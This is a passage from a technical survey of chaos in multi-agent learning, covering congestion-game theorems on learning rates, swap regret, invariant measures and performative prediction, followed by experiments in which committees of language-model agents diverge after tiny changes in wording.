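The theorems do not settle what happens when some agents react strongly and others weakly. Bielawski and colleagues simulated one such population, with 999 types of agents whose values of a ranged from 6 to 42, and found chaotic behavior. Total traffic on each road still averages to its equilibrium value, but in a simulation with two types of agents, each type's average differed from its equilibrium value.

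### Does a smaller learning rate solve the problem?

The main objection to these results is that agents could learn more slowly, since a small enough learning rate restores convergence for any given population and costs. With equal roads and linear costs, any rate below about 8/N is small enough. Standard guarantees of low regret already assume a shrinking rate, which eventually falls below any threshold.

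Chotibut and colleagues replied that this can take a long time. If the rate is 1/√t in round t, a falls below 8 after about (N/8)² rounds, which is about 43 years for 1,000 commuters who update once a day. If the population grows in proportion to √t, a stays constant.

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues added that agents would need to know the size of the population and the shape of the cost function to choose a suitable learning rate. They considered two identical roads whose cost is the traffic raised to the power p. For 100 agents, the equilibrium is stable up to a rate of about 0.04 if p is 1, 0.0004 if p is 2 and 0.000005 if p is 3. An agent who misjudges p could therefore choose a rate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

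They also proved that above the threshold, almost every path ends in a cycle of length two, and that average total cost approaches 2^p times the optimum as a grows. If the agents split evenly between the two roads, each agent's cost is (1/2)^p of what it would be if they all took the same one. Bounds based on equilibria grow only in proportion to p/ln p. For p = 10, 2^p is 1,024, while p/ln p is about 4.3.

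The theorem proves that this cycle is a regular alternation between two states, although the paper sometimes calls it chaotic. The factor of 2^p is a limit, but the system gets close to it quickly when costs are steep. With p = 4, the formula in the proof gives an average cost of about 14 times the optimum, out of a maximum of 16, as soon as the equilibrium becomes unstable.

When costs are steep, even a rate below the threshold may not lead to convergence, because the theorem guarantees it only from starts near the equilibrium. In this paper's units, the threshold for p = 4 is a = 8. At a = 7.23, the same formula gives a cycle between shares of 0.05 and 0.95. The cycle attracts nearby paths, and its cost is about 12 times the optimum.

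The reply is convincing about fast learning but weaker about convergence in general. Piliouras and colleagues calculate the learning rate at which agents converge fastest, and choosing that rate does require precise knowledge. It is half the highest stable rate, so with linear costs the system becomes unstable once the population more than doubles. With costs of degree four (p = 4), population growth of 19 percent is enough to make it unstable.

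But agents who only want to converge eventually don't need exact values. They can choose a cautious learning rate using upper limits on the population and on how steeply costs rise, though they will learn more slowly. Suppose 1,000 agents on equal roads with linear costs use the rate that would be best for a million. They need about 700 rounds to halve a small deviation from equilibrium, whereas the best rate for 1,000 agents removes it almost at once. That delay would be a serious problem for daily commuters but perhaps not for software that updates many times a second.

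Another solution is to change the learning rule. The linear version of MWU from the 2017 paper converges in every congestion game with finitely many agents, but it too needs an upper limit on cost.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on how strongly agents react in practice. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people often react strongly, with estimated intensities sometimes 10 or higher. These estimates come from various games and don't show that real traffic is above the threshold.

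### Chaos with low regret

Slow learning works on the two roads because the game has a potential, which small enough steps always reduce. In other games, chaos can persist however small the steps are. Piliouras and colleagues showed this in 2026 with a game in which six agents, each with two actions, follow the continuous-time replicator equations.

The agents in this game even have very low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much an agent could have saved in hindsight by consistently replacing one action with another, such as taking the south road on every day it took the north road. Low swap regret is a stricter condition than low ordinary regret. If every agent's swap regret per round goes to zero, the overall record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain from such a replacement.

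In the six-agent game, total swap regret stays below a fixed limit, so average swap regret after T units of time falls in proportion to 1/T. Each agent's average mixed strategy also converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the strategies themselves show Lyapunov chaos, with small differences growing by a factor of e about every 20 units of time.

To build the game, the authors started from a known chaotic system of three populations, each of which also plays against itself. They gave each population a twin to play against instead of itself. If twins start with identical mixes, they stay identical and reproduce the original chaos.

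The chaos depends on this symmetry, and a starting point picked at random would almost never have it. When the twins started with a difference of about one part in 100,000, the simulated paths left the chaotic region. Four of the six agents settled on single actions, and the other two kept cycling. Tiny changes in the initial difference affected which cycle they ended up in.

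## 2022 to 2026: What can still be predicted, and how far the results apply to AI systems

A system can have predictable long-run statistics even when its exact values can't be forecast far ahead. A textbook example is the rule new x = 4x(1 − x), for numbers between 0 and 1. Errors roughly double every round, so an error in the sixteenth decimal place ruins a forecast after about 50 rounds. Yet in the long run, almost every path spends a third of its rounds below 1/4 and averages 1/2.

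*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026), by Bielawski, Chotibut, Piliouras and two colleagues, applies this idea to commuters who choose between two roads using MWU.

### Forecasting frequencies instead of states

A natural invariant measure is the long-run distribution over states that paths from a sizable set of starting points settle into. If the share of commuters on road one alternates between 0.145 and 0.855, the measure gives each value a weight of 1/2. If the share moves chaotically, the measure can cover ranges of values, like a histogram of daily shares whose shape stops changing as more days are added.

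Anyone who knows this distribution can calculate the long-run average of any quantity that depends continuously on the traffic, such as total cost. When traffic keeps fluctuating, the average total cost is higher than at equilibrium, and the distribution determines by how much.

In the long run, both roads cost the same on average, so the best fixed choice in hindsight costs as much as the equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues note that an agent's average regret per round therefore tends to N times the average of (x − b)², where N is the total traffic, x is the share on road one and b is the equilibrium value of x.

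### When the starting point decides the outcome

The long-run distribution can depend on where the commuters start. In one of the paper's examples, b is 0.3868 and a, the parameter that combines population size and learning rate, is 26. If 4 percent of commuters start on road one, the share on that road settles into a four-round cycle of about 0.045, 0.997, 0.00004 and 0.505. If 96 percent start there, it settles into a six-round cycle of about 0.956, 0.00001, 0.159, 0.986, 0.00001 and 0.219.

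The average share is 0.3868 in both cycles, but total cost is about 1.69 times the equilibrium cost in the first and 1.75 times in the second. So a forecaster who knows a and b can predict the average traffic, but also needs the starting point to predict the average cost.

Bielawski and colleagues found many other combinations in the same game. Near a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875, there is a single chaotic distribution and no attracting cycle. For some values of a between 27 and 27.01, two separate chaotic distributions coexist. An attracting cycle can also coexist with a chaotic distribution, and the starting point then determines whether traffic becomes regular.

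The evidence for these cases is partly numerical. To show that the single chaotic distribution exists, the authors needed values of a and b for which two particular paths land exactly on certain points. They plotted the relevant curves along the edges of a rectangle of parameter values, then used a topological argument to show that the rectangle contains suitable values. Several other cases rest on computer-drawn diagrams. The authors also warn that small changes in a and b can change the system's behavior unpredictably, so a forecaster may need to know both values very precisely.

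The paper also does not prove that every pair of a and b has a natural invariant measure. For a simpler family of rules, which includes 4x(1 − x), the mathematician Mikhail Lyubich proved that almost every member has either an attracting cycle or a chaotic distribution that covers whole ranges of values. The authors suspect that the same holds for the two-road game. Their examples describe the whole population with one number, and the paper leaves games with more dimensions as an open problem.

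### Li-Yorke chaos that almost no path follows

In this paper, a system can count as chaotic even when almost every starting point leads to the same attracting cycle. One theorem proves that this happens when b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, and that the cycle has length n.

When b = 0.4, or 2/5, and a = 50, the share on road one settles into a five-round cycle of about 0.992, 0, 0.008, 1 and 0. This value of a corresponds to about 475 agents at a learning rate of 0.1. A commuter who watched two weeks of traffic could predict every later day.

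Yet this system has Li-Yorke chaos, because a path starting at 0.3 meets the condition Chotibut and colleagues used in 2019 to establish a cycle of length three. That path, however, is within 0.01 of the five-round cycle after one round. The system also has infinitely many other cycles and uncountably many erratic paths, but a path from a randomly chosen starting point would almost never follow them.

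Total cost in this cycle is almost twice the equilibrium cost. In simulations for their 2025 paper, Bielawski and colleagues found that chaotic traffic can have a lower cost than regular cycles.

The theorem is most useful when n is small. The value 0.3868 is also a fraction, 967/2500, so it would produce a cycle of 2,500 rounds once a is large enough. With one commute a day, that cycle would take almost seven years to repeat. Erratic behavior can be common at moderate values of a. Bielawski and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that when a family of one-dimensional rules passes from a stable equilibrium to Li-Yorke chaos, many parameter values in between typically make the system sensitive to its starting point.

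### Warnings about training AI

Piliouras and his co-authors have connected this theory to AI in several papers. In 2019, Cheung and Piliouras applied their result on zero-sum games to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks, one that produces images and one that tries to tell them apart from real ones. Cheung and Piliouras called their theorem "a cautionary tale" about training GANs and wrote that thoroughly understanding the training "might be downright impossible due to emergence of chaos".

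This is an analogy more than a consequence of the theorem. The proof covers players who choose from a fixed list of actions with fixed payoffs, whereas the payoff in a GAN depends on the networks' weights in a much more complicated way. The same paper describes modified training methods, including optimistic ones, that improved GANs in practice.

In AI Singapore's interview *Understanding the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms in Zero-sum Games*, Piliouras mentioned AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs that learned Go through self-play. Both rely on zero-sum games and became very strong players, so instability in simple models doesn't prevent successful training. According to the interview, Piliouras wants to design algorithms that behave predictably and converge.

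Cheung and Tao warned in 2020 that it may be impossible to reproduce a training run exactly, because computers round their numbers and a chaotic system amplifies the rounding errors.

### Models that change what they predict

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up.

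In their model, several agents predict the same number from the same data. Each agent's prediction is a weighted sum of the data's features, with weights that add to 1. The outcome is a baseline plus noise, minus each agent's prediction multiplied by that agent's influence. After each round, the agents adjust their weights to reduce their squared errors, using a version of MWU in which the slope of the error replaces the cost.

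Piliouras and Yu proved a result in each direction:

- **Stability.** If the number of agents and their influences stay fixed, small enough learning rates lead to a point where no agent could predict better, given the outcomes they jointly cause. The agents can start with different weights and learn at different rates, as long as the fastest isn't too many times faster than the slowest. The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as that the resting points are isolated.
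- **Chaos.** If there are two features and all agents share a learning rate, Li-Yorke chaos appears once their total influence is large enough. This holds for any fixed learning rate, however small, provided that neither feature is too strongly correlated with the other.

In Piliouras and Yu's numerical example, the two features are independent and have variances of 3 and 7. If all agents start with the same weights, the weight on the first feature follows the same formula as the share of commuters on road one, with b = 0.7 and a = 20η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate and L is the total influence. The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds about 9.5, which at a learning rate of 0.05 means a total influence above about 8.5. At L = 14, they observed chaotic behavior in their simulation, and it persisted when the agents estimated their errors from random samples.

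They concluded that chaos is inevitable in some settings once the number of agents exceeds a "carrying capacity". That conclusion depends on each new agent adding to the total influence. If ten navigation apps divide the same drivers, their total influence may be no greater than that of one app with all the drivers. The theorem also covers a single agent with enough influence, so competition isn't essential.

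The model also assumes that predictions push the outcome away from themselves, as when drivers fill a road that was predicted to be clear. The theorem doesn't cover predictions that push the outcome towards themselves, as when an investment fund buys what it expects to rise. In a talk on the paper, Piliouras and Yu suggested traffic prediction, credit scoring and police patrols as applications, but they gave no estimates of influence for any of them.

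### From theorems to deployed agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment that carries Piliouras's name. He was one of its advisors, and the report states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. It lists chaos among several "destabilising dynamics", along with feedback loops, cycles and abrupt shifts in behavior.

The authors wrote that chaos is possible in many kinds of multi-agent learning and can become the norm as the number of agents grows. They knew of no cases in the frontier AI systems of early 2025, and noted that most research had studied small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. Their suggestions for critical systems include forced pauses and limits on how often agents update and how many interact.

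Their main real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they didn't cause it. The episode shows that automated agents can make a market more unstable, but a sudden crash is not evidence of chaos in the mathematical sense.

The study that extended Galla and Farmer's simulations to more players provides independent evidence on how general chaos is. It used random payoffs instead of a designed game, and very small learning steps, so the instability didn't come from overreaction in single rounds. It also calculated how quickly players must forget old payoffs, relative to how strongly they react to them, for learning to settle on a unique equilibrium.

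When the players' payoffs are unrelated, this ratio must exceed the square root of e(p − 1), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. In the study's units, the threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 5 for ten and 16 for a hundred. The calculation assumes a very large number of actions, but the simulations included at most five players with four actions each. Players who forget too slowly mostly behave chaotically when their interests are opposed, but tend to settle on one of many equilibria when their interests are shared.

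All these results assume that the game stays the same and that agents follow a known learning rule. Most also assume that agents learn what every action would have earned, including the ones they didn't take. But an agent built on a language model usually has fixed weights while it works, and adapts through the text in its context and any notes it keeps. Its developers may retrain it, and its tasks and the agents around it can change.

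The theorems therefore don't apply directly to such agents. They more closely fit software that repeatedly adjusts a few numbers in response to results, such as automated bidders. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others showing that these bidders can fail to settle on bidding their true values, even in auctions where doing so is the best strategy.

### Experiments with language models

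Researchers have begun to measure sensitivity to starting conditions in groups of language-model agents. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds, using 12 scenarios with three options each.

In the first part of the experiment, the researchers removed all randomness, so identical inputs always produced identical discussions. The agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers ran each scenario in 20 versions that differed only in wording or formatting. The committees' average preferences drifted apart over the rounds in nearly all scenarios, and the final decision often changed. When the agents judged the question once without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to the wording.

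In the second part, they repeated identical discussions using commercial models at temperature 0, a setting that should nearly eliminate randomness. On one health-policy question, they fitted an exponential growth rate to the distance between runs from round 3 to round 20:

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Implied growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
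| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

A fivefold increase over 17 rounds is too little to distinguish exponential growth from other kinds. Commercial systems can also introduce new random differences in every round, so some of the growth may not come from amplification. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated runs are weaker evidence than the first part, and they don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

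They also found that, in all four scenarios, the runs diverged more slowly when agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15. This resembles the stabilizing effect of forgetting in the two-road game, though the mechanism may be quite different. The committees had no payoffs to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test the game-theoretic results directly.

In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced the effect to single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The model always chose the token with the highest score, and they slightly altered its internal state at selected tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two best tokens had nearly equal scores, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the best token had a clear lead.

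The researchers ran 15 of the changed discussions to the end. All 15 continued with different text, but only three reached a different decision. Because they had selected these cases, three in 15 doesn't estimate how often a changed discussion reaches a different decision in practice. They also didn't test whether a group amplifies such changes more than a single model does.

The clearest evidence of chaos comes from a single model. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) repeatedly fed a model a weighted blend of all its possible next tokens while keeping the prompt fixed. Depending on the settings, the model either repeated a loop of text or behaved chaotically. Jones then changed only how the computer grouped the runs for processing, which affects rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 looping ones. Cheung and Tao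 warned about this problem. However, ordinary text generation works differently, because the model commits to one token at a time and its context keeps growing.

There is also evidence that groups of agents settle. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent as having a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling it back during discussion. In the experiments, the groups settled within the range of their members' anchors. This is compatible with the committee results, because a group can settle every time and still reach a different decision after a small change in wording. Similarly, the commuters at a = 26 always end up in a regular cycle, but their starting point determines which one.
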